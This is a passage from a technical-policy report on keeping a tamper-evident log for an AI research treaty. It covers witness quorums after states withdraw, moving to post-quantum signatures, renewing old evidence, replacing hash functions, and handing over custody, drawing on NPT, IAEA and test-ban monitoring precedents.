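If one state leaves, the parties can keep the quorum of six, which makes a split view harder but means the log can tolerate fewer absences. If two leave, a quorum of five restores the original requirement of three double signers and allows two absences. The parties can make this change after the departures, because the seven remaining witnesses are enough to cosign it under the old rule.

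After three departures, all six remaining witnesses would have to cosign a change lowering the quorum, so one broken computer or unwilling government could block it. If four leave, the remaining five can't reach the old quorum of six, so no verifier would accept the log's next checkpoint, even one that recorded a lower quorum. The log must therefore record the new rule, with six cosignatures, before the fourth state leaves. For safety, the parties should make the change before the third leaves. A treaty can give them time by requiring notice of withdrawal.

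The parties must not lower the quorum while the departing agencies' keys still count. With a quorum of four and nine valid keys, a custodian could show one version to four honest witnesses and a different one to the other five, and both versions would meet the quorum. The new quorum and the shorter list of witnesses should take effect at the same record number.

Verifiers that miss the change remain exposed. One that still uses the old rule accepts signatures from any six of the nine witnesses, while an updated one accepts any four of the remaining five. These two quorums can overlap in as few as 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 witness. If the four departed agencies sign a false version, the custodian needs only one remaining witness to sign both versions, and can get the sixth signature from an honest witness by showing it only the false one. Each party should therefore confirm that its software no longer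 applies the old rule to larger checkpoints.

Recruiting replacements would preserve more of the protection, but they should start work before the witnesses they replace leave, so that they have their own checkpoints to compare. Adding two witnesses to the original nine while keeping the quorum at six would reduce the number of required double signers from three to one. Forgotten old keys cause the same kind of damage. Raising the quorum to seven out of eleven would bring the number back to three.

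## Moving to post-quantum signatures and saving old evidence

The rules for stolen keys assume that a forger has to steal the private key. A large enough quantum computer could instead calculate it from the public key, which the trust list publishes. Nobody has built such a computer, but a record that has to stay believable until 2060 should be protected against the possibility.

### What a quantum computer could forge

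Most logs and witnesses sign with elliptic-curve algorithms such as Ed25519. The private key is a secret number m, and the public key is a point Q on a curve, which the owner finds by adding a fixed point to itself m times. A laptop that has m computes Q almost instantly. No known method lets an ordinary computer work back from Q to m in any useful time, but an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 would let a quantum computer do it. The same algorithm would break RSA, the other common signature method. Nobody yet knows whether a quantum computer capable of these attacks can be built. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote out both attacks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

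Suppose that in 2045 a state has a quantum computer that can calculate private keys from public ones, and it wants to invent a record from 2033. It looks up the public keys that the log and six of its witnesses used that year and calculates the seven private keys. It then makes up a list of records, signs a checkpoint over it, and adds six cosignatures dated 4 May 2033. Every signature verifies, so a ministry that kept no checkpoints from 2033 can't tell the forged checkpoint from a genuine one.

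Most of the precautions against theft fail against this attack. Destroying a retired private key doesn't help, because the attacker can compute it from the public key. Having nine agencies guard nine keys in nine buildings doesn't help either if all nine use the same kind of signature. The forward-secure scheme with weekly keys also fails if those keys are elliptic-curve keys, since each signature comes with that week's public key. Pre-rotation does somewhat better. While only the hash of the custodian's next public key has been published, an attacker has no point Q to start from, so he can't appoint a false successor in advance, but he can still forge records from the past.

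Hashes withstand quantum attacks much better than signatures do. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, a post about how a Google team that develops log software is preparing, explains that the best general quantum method would reduce the security of a 256-bit hash to 128 bits. A forger would then need about 2¹²⁸ steps to replace an old record under a known root hash, which would take about ten million trillion years at a trillion steps per second. A root hash kept from 2033 would still expose an altered record in 2055, but the signatures would no longer show anyone but its keeper whose root it was or when the witnesses saw it.

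### How large the machine would have to be

Estimates distinguish logical qubits, the error-free units an algorithm is written in, from the physical qubits needed to build them. Each logical qubit takes many physical qubits because physical qubits have frequent errors.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The attack would take at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates (a basic operation on three qubits), or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. On superconducting hardware, it would run in minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The estimate is for the curve Bitcoin uses, but Ed25519 keys are about the same size and should be about as hard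 to break.

Other designs need fewer qubits but more time. Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin’s cryptography* reports an estimate by the company Oratomic and university researchers for machines that hold single atoms with lasers. IonQ, which builds quantum computers from trapped ions, has published its own estimate. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) covers attacks on RSA using cat qubits, which are designed to make one of the two main kinds of error very rare.

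| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Oratomic, as reported by Crypto Valley Journal | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
| IonQ | 256-bit elliptic curve | 20,000 | Under 26 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

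These calculations describe machines that don't exist, and some of the people making them have money at stake. The Oratomic paper's nine authors all own shares in the company, and IonQ sells the type of hardware it analyses. In 2025 a Caltech group demonstrated an array of 6,100 atoms, but trapping atoms is far easier than running an error-corrected calculation on them for ten days.

But the number of operations needed has kept falling. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites an estimate from Initio Intelligence of about 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates, well under half of Google's count, though it uses between 1,380 and 2,022 logical qubits. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a circuit that uses only 893 logical qubits to add two points on the curve, the step that the attack repeats.

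Babbush and colleagues expect slow quantum computers, such as those built from atoms or ions, to threaten only keys that have been public for a long time. These would include the keys that some Bitcoin users leave exposed and a treaty's public keys, which have to stay available for decades. Breaking the seven keys in the example would take about 70 days at Oratomic's speed and half a year at IonQ's. Crypto Valley Journal gives roughly nine minutes per key for Google's design, so all seven would take about an hour.

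The public may not hear about the first such machine. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits and published only a mathematical proof that they have them, because they think researchers should stop publishing improved attacks in detail. An intelligence service would have even more reason to keep its machine secret. The treaty's parties therefore can't wait for an announcement before switching to post-quantum signatures.

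### Dates for abandoning the old signatures

Google has set itself a target of 2029 for moving to post-quantum cryptography, and Transparency.dev reports similar commitments by Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt.

The US timetable is longer. NIST settled it in October 2026 in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST plans to deprecate the vulnerable algorithms after 2030, meaning agencies may keep using them at some risk, and to disallow them after 2035. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the 2030 date covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so switching to longer keys doesn't extend the deadline. Disallowing an algorithm bars agencies from using it to protect anything new, so an inspector could still check an old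 elliptic-curve signature in 2040, though the signature might no longer prove anything by then.

The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 2026) requires important federal systems to use post-quantum signatures sooner, by 31 December 2031.

A treaty log that opens in 2031 should use post-quantum signatures from its first checkpoint. MeriTalk cites NIST's finding that past algorithm changes took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. NIST published its first post-quantum signature standards in August 2024, so at that pace the change would finish between 2034 and 2044. The signing hardware may be the slowest part for a new log. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* puts the wait for US certification of a cryptographic module at about 18 months or longer.

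### ML-DSA in log software and what it costs in storage

The main replacement is ML-DSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a C2SP specification, recommends ML-DSA for new witnesses. It uses the smallest version, ML-DSA-44, because that version has some margin above the usual 128-bit security level.

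Working software for post-quantum log signatures already exists. Transparency.dev reports that Google's TrustFabric team has added ML-DSA to Tessera, its program for running logs, and that the team's staging witnesses now return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures. These are test witnesses, so there is still little experience of running them for years under attack. Some logs built with Tessera also sign their checkpoints with ML-DSA. The team intends to phase out other signatures eventually.

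ML-DSA's drawback is that a signature takes 2,420 bytes instead of 64, and a public key 1,312 instead of 32. This is a serious problem for websites. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Merkle Tree Certificates* that two SCTs and the signature on the certificate would add 7,260 bytes to a connection. In their design, the certificate authority puts certificates in a hash tree and signs the root, so one signature covers many certificates. An up-to-date browser that already has the root needs only an inclusion proof.

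A treaty log works that way from the start, because each signature covers the whole tree. With hourly checkpoints, the log produces about 263,000 of them in thirty years. If each has ten signatures, one from the custodian and nine from witnesses, the totals are:

- 263,000 × 10 × 64 bytes = 0.17 gigabytes with Ed25519
- 263,000 × 10 × 2,420 bytes = 6.4 gigabytes with ML-DSA-44

The signatures for 100 data centres would take up 640 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. To check one record, a verifier downloads one checkpoint with about 24 kilobytes of signatures.

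Signing individual records would take more storage. If the data centre signs each of 30 million records, so that an intruder at the agency can't invent any, ML-DSA signatures add 73 gigabytes to 30 gigabytes of records. The data centre could avoid most of that increase by signing one root hash for each hour's records.

### ML-DSA alone or two signatures together

Engineers disagree about whether to keep an elliptic-curve signature beside the new one. Sigstore, the software-signing system, has had to consider this because people may check its signatures decades later. Conner's *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* proposes that its log sign every receipt and checkpoint with both ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method, and ML-DSA, which he calls the least disruptive change. Log entries would grow from about 1.7 to 6.4 kilobytes, and the certificates and software signatures around the log would stay vulnerable.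 Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* prefers to use the migration to redesign Sigstore around its log, so that the metadata for checking a signature shrinks to a signed checkpoint.

A log can sign each checkpoint with both its old algorithm and ML-DSA, either to keep old software working or to guard against a flaw in ML-DSA. For the first purpose, a verifier accepts either signature, but for the second it must require both. Accepting either is only as secure as the weaker algorithm, because a forger with a quantum computer can forge the old signature and leave out the ML-DSA one. A log that uses an overlap to change algorithms should therefore end it at a stated record number, after which verifiers no longer accept the old signature alone.

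A good argument for requiring both signatures is that cryptographers have studied elliptic curves for much longer than ML-DSA, and new software tends to have mistakes in it. Until someone has a quantum computer, a forger would have to break both algorithms. The extra signature adds less than 3% to the size. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*, NIST permits such combinations, at least for encryption, as the more conservative and more demanding option.

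However, combining elliptic-curve and ML-DSA signatures gives each witness two keys to guard and replace, and its cosignature stops counting if it loses either. US budget officials, as quoted in *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, call combined schemes "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". The elliptic-curve signature also stops offering protection once a quantum computer can break it, which may happen early in the life of a treaty running to 2060. If someone then found a flaw in ML-DSA in 2045, the elliptic-curve signature would no longer prevent forgery.

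Supporting several signature algorithms creates a risk if the data being verified determines which one is used. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* describes a flaw in some libraries for web login tokens, which accepted tokens that named "none" as their signature algorithm, so anyone could forge one. Sigstore now has a fixed list of permitted algorithm combinations, and the verifier's settings determine which apply. C2SP's format offers similar protection because the verifier's settings tie each witness's key to one type of signature, and the verifier ignores any line that doesn't match.

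A treaty log starting in 2031 has no old verifiers to support, so it doesn't need a second signature alongside ML-DSA for compatibility. There is still reason to guard against a flaw in ML-DSA, but an elliptic-curve signature is the wrong choice for protection that has to last thirty years.

### Hash-based signatures as a safeguard

A better partner is a signature that depends only on a hash function. The simplest kind works as follows:

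1. The signer generates 512 random secrets of 32 bytes, two for each bit of a 256-bit hash, and publishes the hash of every secret. These hashes are the public key.
2. To sign a message, she hashes it. For each bit of the result she reveals one of the two secrets, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
3. The verifier hashes the 256 revealed secrets and compares them with the public key.

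A forger would need secrets the signer never revealed to sign another message, and would have to reverse the hash function to get them. But each key can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more secrets and let a forger mix secrets from the two. Practical schemes put many such keys under one hash tree.

Hash-based signatures suit a log because the log already relies on its hash function. If SHA-256 failed badly enough to break the signatures, the tree would be at risk too. A lattice signature adds an assumption that the rest of the record doesn't need.

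NIST's standard for signatures of this kind, SLH-DSA, lets one key sign an enormous number of messages, and the signer doesn't have to track which parts of the key she has used. Its smallest signatures at the lowest security level take 7,856 bytes. Ten signatures on every hourly checkpoint would total about 21 gigabytes over thirty years, which is a manageable amount to store. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft that adds versions for keys that sign only a limited number of times. A log key that signs hourly for three years makes about 26,000 signatures, so these versions may suit it well.

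Two other hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, have smaller signatures but require the signer to record which one-time keys it has used. An agency that restored its signing computer from last week's backup would reuse that week's keys, which could make forgery possible. SLH-DSA needs no such record, so it is safer for witnesses, whose operators already have trouble keeping their stored checkpoints current.

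Nobody has published a practical attack on ML-DSA, but other post-quantum schemes have failed. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, then a finalist in NIST's competition for new signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow, unlike ML-DSA, didn't use lattices. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, and within about a week two readers independently found an error that he couldn't fix. His algorithm wouldn't have broken ML-DSA directly, but until the error was found, experts couldn't rule out a danger to lattice schemes.

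AI may bring such surprises more often. CoinGape's *NSA Calls for Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from a cryptocurrency news site, covers an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December 2026. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move, and cited discoveries by advanced AI companies that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. In a separate statement with two other US bodies, it said that these advances pose no immediate global threat to existing cryptography. These statements are too vague to count as evidence against ML-DSA or any other particular algorithm. The NSA also still recommends lattice schemes, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew of a serious flaw in them. But a treaty that relied on one mathematical problem until 2060 would be at risk if AI helped someone solve it before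 then, and the extra signatures needed to avoid that dependence take up only about 21 gigabytes.

### How to save elliptic-curve evidence

A log that has used ML-DSA from the start doesn't yet need to protect its old evidence from quantum computers. But suppose several states agree on a pilot in January 2027 and use Ed25519 because their existing hardware supports it. By the end of 2029, the pilot log has three million records and 26,304 hourly checkpoints, each with ten signatures that quantum computers may later be able to forge.

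Archivists have long dealt with this problem, because courts may need signed documents decades later. *Evidence Record Syntax* (RFC 4998), a 2007 internet standard by Tobias Gondrom, Ralf Brandner and Ulrich Pordesch, describes how an archive can hash its documents into a tree and have a timestamp authority sign and date the root. Before that signature becomes weak, the archive gets a new timestamp over the old one, made with a stronger algorithm. A later reader checks the chain from the newest timestamp backwards, confirming that each was still secure on the date of the next. An old signature remains usable as evidence even after such signatures become easy to forge, because the chain shows that it existed before forgery was possible.

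For the pilot log, the treaty parties could do the same with witnesses in place of the timestamp authority:

1. They choose the last checkpoint to rely on Ed25519 alone, with three million records, and each party brings its own copies of everything up to it.
2. They gather every checkpoint and cosignature, every version of the trust list with its public keys and dates, the quorum rules, and any notices of theft. The signatures come to about 17 megabytes.
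3. They check all the signatures and compare the copies. A missing checkpoint or a conflict between two copies is much easier to settle now, while a valid signature still means something.
4. They hash the collected files into a tree with a single root hash.
5. The custodian enters that root hash in the log as a record and signs the next checkpoint with its new ML-DSA and SLH-DSA keys. Each witness confirms that the root matches the files it checked, then cosigns with its new keys.
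6. Every party keeps the full collection. It contains no data centre's records, only hashes and signatures, so rivals can hold it without learning anyone's secrets.

The parties should also put the root hash somewhere that doesn't depend on signatures, such as an annex to a treaty document that each foreign ministry prints and stores. An attacker who could forge signatures with a quantum computer still couldn't change the 32-byte hash on paper in twelve capitals.

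Suppose an inspector in 2055 wants to verify a checkpoint dated 3 March 2028. She first checks the new signatures on the renewal record, then an inclusion proof of 15 hashes, which shows that the checkpoint was in the collection. Finally, she checks the checkpoint's own Ed25519 signatures. If they verify, they are genuine, provided that nobody could forge Ed25519 signatures by the end of 2029. If ML-DSA weakens in 2045, the parties can repeat the renewal with a stronger scheme and sign the 2029 evidence as it stands.

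A log that keeps the same hash tree through the change preserves part of this evidence automatically. Its first checkpoint with new signatures covers all three million earlier records and shows that they existed by the checkpoint's date, which is enough for many purposes. But suppose an informant exposes a job in June 2028, and its owner claims to have declared it that March. A checkpoint from 2030 can't show whether the declaration came before or after the informant's disclosure, so only the old, dated cosignatures can settle the dispute.

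### What is lost if renewal comes too late

Suppose the parties put off the renewal until 2040, and someone has secretly had a working quantum computer since 2036. The parties could still collect and sign everything, but the new signatures would show only that the files existed in 2040. Some of those files could be forgeries made since 2036 that pass verification.

Parties with their own copies would still know what they had received. If twelve states with conflicting interests all produce the same root hash for March 2028, it is very probably genuine. But if they produce two different hashes, the signatures can no longer show which is genuine. A state that joined in 2041 would have no copy of its own from 2028, so it would have to take another party's word for what the log contained.

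Honest records would lose value as evidence too. A state confronted with a genuine checkpoint from 2028 could say that a rival with a quantum computer had forged it. This would be easier than falsely reporting a stolen key, because the state wouldn't have to explain how an intruder got in or admit that its agency was careless. The claim fails if the checkpoint was renewed before quantum computers could forge its signature.

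Nobody can know the date of the first successful forgery, so the treaty should set a renewal date in advance. The end of 2029 would match Google's target. Renewing five years early takes a few days' work and some megabytes of storage, but a delay of even one year could make it impossible to prove who made the pilot's records or when.

### Replacing the hash function

Renewing signatures works only while the hash function is sound, so changing the hash function needs its own procedure.

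In a collision attack, someone constructs two inputs with the same hash. A dishonest custodian could prepare a harmless record and an incriminating one that share a hash, log one, and later show whichever suits him. He has to prepare both before he logs either, so the attack threatens only records logged after it became possible.

A second-preimage attack is much worse. The attacker takes an existing record and finds a different one with the same hash. He could then replace a record from 2031 without changing any root, and every signature and proof would still verify.

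Collisions in a hash function usually become feasible long before second preimages do. Researchers produced MD5 collisions in 2004, and more than twenty years later nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on MD5. The treaty's parties would therefore probably have time to act, but they should start using a new hash function for new records as soon as collisions look feasible, and protect the old records well before second preimages look feasible.

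When a hash function weakens, *Evidence Record Syntax* requires the archive to hash all the original documents again with a new function, together with the old timestamps, because a new timestamp over the old hashes would still depend on the weak function. For a treaty log, inspectors would read the stored records, confirm that they produce the old root, and compute a new root with the new function. The custodian and witnesses would then sign a statement that both roots cover the same records. Unlike renewing signatures, this needs access to the records. The witnesses don't see the records, so they would have to rely on the inspectors or on parties that hold copies.

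*Polymorphic Merkle Logs* (DeHerrera and Collier, 2026) proposes a log that supports several hash functions at once and never rehashes its old records. The functions share one tree structure, but the log computes separate hashes and a separate root for each. Suppose a log has five million records under SHA-256 and then adds SHA3-256. In the SHA3-256 version of the tree, the first five million places hold a fixed filler value, the hash of a single reserved byte. The log can compute the hashes of large blocks of filler in advance, so adding the function takes a few dozen steps. From record 5,000,001 onward, the log hashes each record under every active function. It signs all the roots together, along with a statement of when each function was active.

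The filler protects nothing, as DeHerrera and Collier acknowledge. Old records stay bound to the old hash function, and anyone who finds second preimages for it can replace those records without any monitor noticing. DeHerrera and Collier accept this because hashing billions of entries again would take too much computation. A treaty log is much smaller, and a laptop can hash its 30 gigabytes of records in a few minutes, so the treaty can have the full protection that their design gives up.

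A treaty also shouldn't rely on the paper's design yet because it seems to have had little outside scrutiny. Employees of Cyphrpunk, a small company, wrote the paper and published it themselves in May 2026, apparently without peer review. They had a computer check five theorems about the shape of the tree, and they report 80 software tests. But the proofs treat the hash functions as ideal, and nobody seems to have run the design with outside witnesses.

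### When parties insist on different algorithms

The parties to an agreement that includes the United States and China might not be able to settle on one signature algorithm. The executive order directs the US Secretary of State to encourage other governments to adopt the algorithms NIST has standardized. China has its own national standards, including the signature algorithm SM2 and the hash function SM3. SM2 uses elliptic curves, so a quantum computer would break it too. In February 2025 China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards opened a worldwide call for new public-key, hash and encryption algorithms to standardize. A Chinese witness may therefore have to sign with something other than ML-DSA. South Korea, a US ally, also chose its own signature algorithms, HAETAE and AIMer, in a competition that ended in January 2025.

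Requirements can conflict even within one government. The NSA's rules for national security systems require ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA, with signatures of 4,627 bytes, and exclude SLH-DSA. C2SP's cosignature format supports only ML-DSA-44 and Ed25519. A US witness run by a civilian agency could use ML-DSA-44 with SLH-DSA as a safeguard, but an agency under the NSA's rules would need an exemption to use either one. The treaty's drafters would need to define more signature types, which is a modest amount of work, and every party's verifiers would have to support all of them.

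If witnesses use different signature algorithms, the quorum should be set with the failure of one algorithm in mind. Suppose three of the nine witnesses sign with ML-DSA, three with a Chinese algorithm and three with a third kind. If one algorithm fails, a forger can produce three witnesses' cosignatures. With a quorum of six, a split view needs only three witnesses to sign both versions of the log, and the forger could supply all three. A quorum of seven would survive the failure of any one algorithm, though the log could then tolerate only two absent witnesses instead of three.

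Mixing algorithms is still safer than having all nine witnesses use only ML-DSA, because a single flaw in it could make every cosignature forgeable. But mixing helps only if the algorithms rest on different mathematics. HAETAE uses lattices, as ML-DSA does, and a new Chinese standard might too. If it does, one discovery about lattices could break several national algorithms together.

A party may also refuse to count signatures from an algorithm it distrusts. If China's verifiers accepted only Chinese algorithms and America's accepted only NIST ones, each side would recognise three or four witnesses and neither would reach a quorum. The treaty could avoid this by having every witness sign each checkpoint twice, once with an algorithm that all parties accept and once with its own government's choice. Verifiers would count the common signature and could also require the national one from witnesses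 that use it. SLH-DSA may be the easiest common choice because its security depends on little besides a hash function, which leaves few places to hide a weakness.

The parties would still have to agree on the hash function, and some may distrust SHA-256 because the NSA designed it. A log with several hash functions might be worth its complexity in this case. If SHA-256 and SM3 both covered every record from the first one, there would be no filler and no unprotected history, and each side could check the whole log with the function it trusts. An inclusion proof in a log of 30 million records would grow from 800 bytes to 1,600. C2SP's checkpoints have room for only one root hash that witnesses vouch for, so the parties would need either a new format or two parallel logs whose records they compare.

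## Who keeps the log when its custodian leaves the agreement

New algorithms and renewed signatures help only if somebody still has the records. A custodian that leaves the agreement takes the log key and the signing computers with it, and perhaps the only complete copy of the log. The remaining parties then need a new custodian to keep the old records available. If the old custodian is gone only because a government abolished the agency that ran the log, or because the company that ran it went bankrupt, the data centre still has jobs to declare, so the new custodian must also accept new records.

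### Notice, no notice, and staying in name only

A custodian that leaves in an orderly way gives notice and keeps the log running until the notice period ends. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) requires a departing state to give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, and to state which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) compare this clause with the one in the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and show that the NPT's drafters copied the earlier clause, adding the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force, requires six months' notice. A US commentary on its withdrawal clause, *Article IX*, lists the treaty's Executive Council and its depositary among those who must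 receive the notice.

Both clauses deal only with the notice. Neither obliges the departing state to hand over what monitoring equipment has recorded on its territory.

A state that leaves suddenly gives no useful notice. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It had first given notice on 12 March 1993, then "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal that June, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). In 2003 it argued that all but one day of the treaty's three-month notice period had already run. Other governments have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid. An AI treaty could avoid that argument by stating that a suspended notice period starts again from the beginning.

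A custodian can also stop cooperating while remaining a party to the agreement. In 1993 and 1994, North Korea let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but refused full inspections. The IAEA's Director General told its board in December 1993 that this limited access no longer gave any meaningful assurance. The following May, North Korea unloaded a reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from establishing the fuel's history, which they had wanted to use to check North Korea's claim that this was the reactor's first load. A log custodian could cause similar damage by signing a checkpoint every hour while refusing to let anyone copy the records.

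Governments can argue for years about whether a state has left an agreement, so the rule for replacing a custodian should depend on its conduct, not its legal status. Custody could pass to someone else when the log has published no checkpoint for 72 hours, or when the inspectorate has been unable to copy new records for seven days. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which has not entered into force, also sets short deadlines. A state has 72 hours to explain itself after a request to inspect it, and the Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request.

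Losing custody shouldn't end a state's membership, since leaving the agreement would release it from the research ban. The test-ban treaty allows its members' conference to suspend the rights and privileges of a state that ignores a request to correct a problem, but the state's obligations continue. Baker and colleagues write that an AI agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or presume that it hides a substantive one.

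### What a state still owes after it leaves

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, sets the general rule. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it, but the withdrawal doesn't affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose from carrying it out beforehand. A forbidden job that State X ran in 2040 therefore remains a violation after X leaves in 2043.

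It's less clear whether X must still let others read the log. X could argue that answering requests is further performance of the agreement, which it no longer owes. The other parties could reply that they gained a right to each record when X entered it. The IAEA had a similar dispute with North Korea in June 1994, when the country withdrew from the agency. The agency considered North Korea's inspection agreement still binding, while North Korea claimed a special position and said it no longer had to let inspectors work.

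Article 70 of the Vienna Convention applies only if the treaty doesn't provide otherwise, so the drafters can settle the question in advance. They could require a custodian that withdraws to still supply complete copies of the log, the means of reading them and a final checkpoint. Writing this duty into the treaty would also help because the United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, although it accepts much of it as customary law. Such a clause would give the other parties a legal claim to the records, but it wouldn't ensure that they receive them.

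### Recordings that left the country and recordings that stayed

In North Korea in 2002, inspectors lost their equipment before the country gave any notice of withdrawal. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart facilities frozen under a 1994 deal with the United States. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, according to an IAEA press release (2002). The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied the same day that both had to stay in place. He also proposed an urgent meeting on how to move from the freeze to normal inspections, according to IAEA records.

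North Korea instead cut most of the seals and disabled surveillance equipment at the reactor, on 21 December according to an IAEA (2002) press release, or on the 22nd according to the fact sheet. By the 24th it had done the same at a fuel fabrication plant and a reprocessing plant, the IAEA (2002) announced. On the 27th it ordered the inspectors out, and the IAEA (2002) scheduled their departure for 31 December, 19 days after the first letter. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT ten days after that. A handover procedure triggered by the formal notice would have started too late.

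According to an IAEA account, the inspectors left with the cut seals and all the video cards and tapes from 15 cameras, after North Korean staff had covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. The recordings survived because they were on media the inspectors could carry and because North Korea let them take the media away. A treaty can arrange for records to be kept on portable media, but it can't rely on a departing state to let inspectors take them.

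In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring measures of its 2015 nuclear deal, while remaining in the NPT. Under a temporary understanding with the IAEA, some cameras went on filming, but Iran kept the recordings, and the agency was to see them only if governments revived the deal, which they didn't. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, inspectors examined the remains of the cameras and found that one camera's storage unit was missing. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed. The IAEA later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken chain of observations that lets inspectors vouch for something without measuring it again.

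A gap in a log of AI research would probably be even harder to repair. Inspectors who return to a nuclear plant can at least weigh the material there, but a chip normally shows no trace of a job it ran two years earlier. The treaty should therefore not let a custodian keep the only copy of a record in its own country, even under seal.

### The keys of the test-ban monitoring stations

The organisation set up to monitor the test ban already collects signed data from states that might one day leave. Its plan provides for 337 stations that detect explosions or radioactive traces. Most are on the territory of states they help to monitor, so other states need assurance that the host hasn't altered the data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 report from Sandia, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, recommended public-key signatures for monitoring that many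 states share. If the stations used secret keys shared with the other states, any state able to check the data could also forge it.

In the system that followed, each station has a tamper-resistant device that holds its private key. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the device generates the key pair, so staff need to upload only the public key. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, explain that the organisation in Vienna runs the system that certifies these public keys. Station operators do part of the work themselves, and in April 2026 CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught them to generate keys and to request and install certificates.

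If a host state left, the organisation could revoke the station's certificate without the state's private key. Anyone could still check the older data, because the revocation lists give the dates between which each certificate was valid. That data would already be in Vienna. Stations that report continuously must deliver 97% of their data within five minutes (Coyne et al.), so a host that cut the connection could withhold very little past data.

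A treaty log could work at a similar pace. For the data centre in the earlier examples, the inspectorate would have to copy only about 114 kilobytes an hour, which almost any connection could carry.

Nobody has seen how the test-ban system works after a withdrawal, because no state can withdraw from a treaty that isn't in force. The nearest case is Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR calls this a concern, but Russia remained a signatory and said it would keep its stations running.

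The organisation is also replacing the key system itself. CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) invited bids by 28 May for a new system that had to be ready by 31 October. The work includes bringing certificates issued by the old software under the new system's control and reporting on the old system's decommissioning. The organisation allowed five months from the bids to the finished installation, even though it was replacing its own system and nobody was obstructing it. A custodian that took over a log within a 90-day notice period would need its computers, software and contracts ready before anyone gave notice.

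The tender is also limited to goods and services from states that have signed the treaty. Under a similar rule, the parties to an AI treaty would have to replace any logging equipment supplied by a departing state's companies.

### Four ways to pass on a log

| Handover | What the leaver has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the private key | Give up the key and keep no copy | Two parties may be able to sign as the log |
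| Destroying the key after a final checkpoint | Sign once more, then destroy every copy | Outsiders can't confirm the destruction, and someone else must keep the records |
| Naming a successor | Sign a notice with the log key | The leaver may choose an ally, or nobody |
| Accepting a successor installed by the others | Nothing, if they already have the records | The leaver may refuse to recognise the successor |

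If X passes its private key to the new custodian, verifiers don't have to change anything, but a valid signature no longer identifies who signed. The key is only a number, so X can keep a copy, and the new custodian can't tell whether it has. If a false record appears in 2044, each can blame the other. Handing over the physical device that holds the key doesn't solve this, because X may have made a backup years earlier.

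Destroying the key avoids giving it to a second party, and is enough if the log needs no more records. If the data centre is still running, key destruction has to be combined with one of the other methods.

If X appoints its successor with its own signature as it leaves, it can't easily disown that custodian later. But X might name a friendly government that would let the records disappear. The parties should therefore choose a standby custodian when the treaty begins, perhaps the inspectorate's own archive or an institute in a state that both blocs accept. If X cooperates, its closing notice names the standby; otherwise, the keeper of the trust list installs it.

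The parties need to make this choice early because treaty procedures are slow. For technical changes, the test-ban treaty's Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, and states then have another 90 days to object. A single objection prevents automatic approval. Choosing an AI treaty's new custodian this way could take twice as long as the notice period, and X could object because it would still be a party.

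### Evidence that a key is gone

No test can show that a copy doesn't exist, but the parties can collect evidence that makes one less likely. Most of it has to date from the creation of the key:

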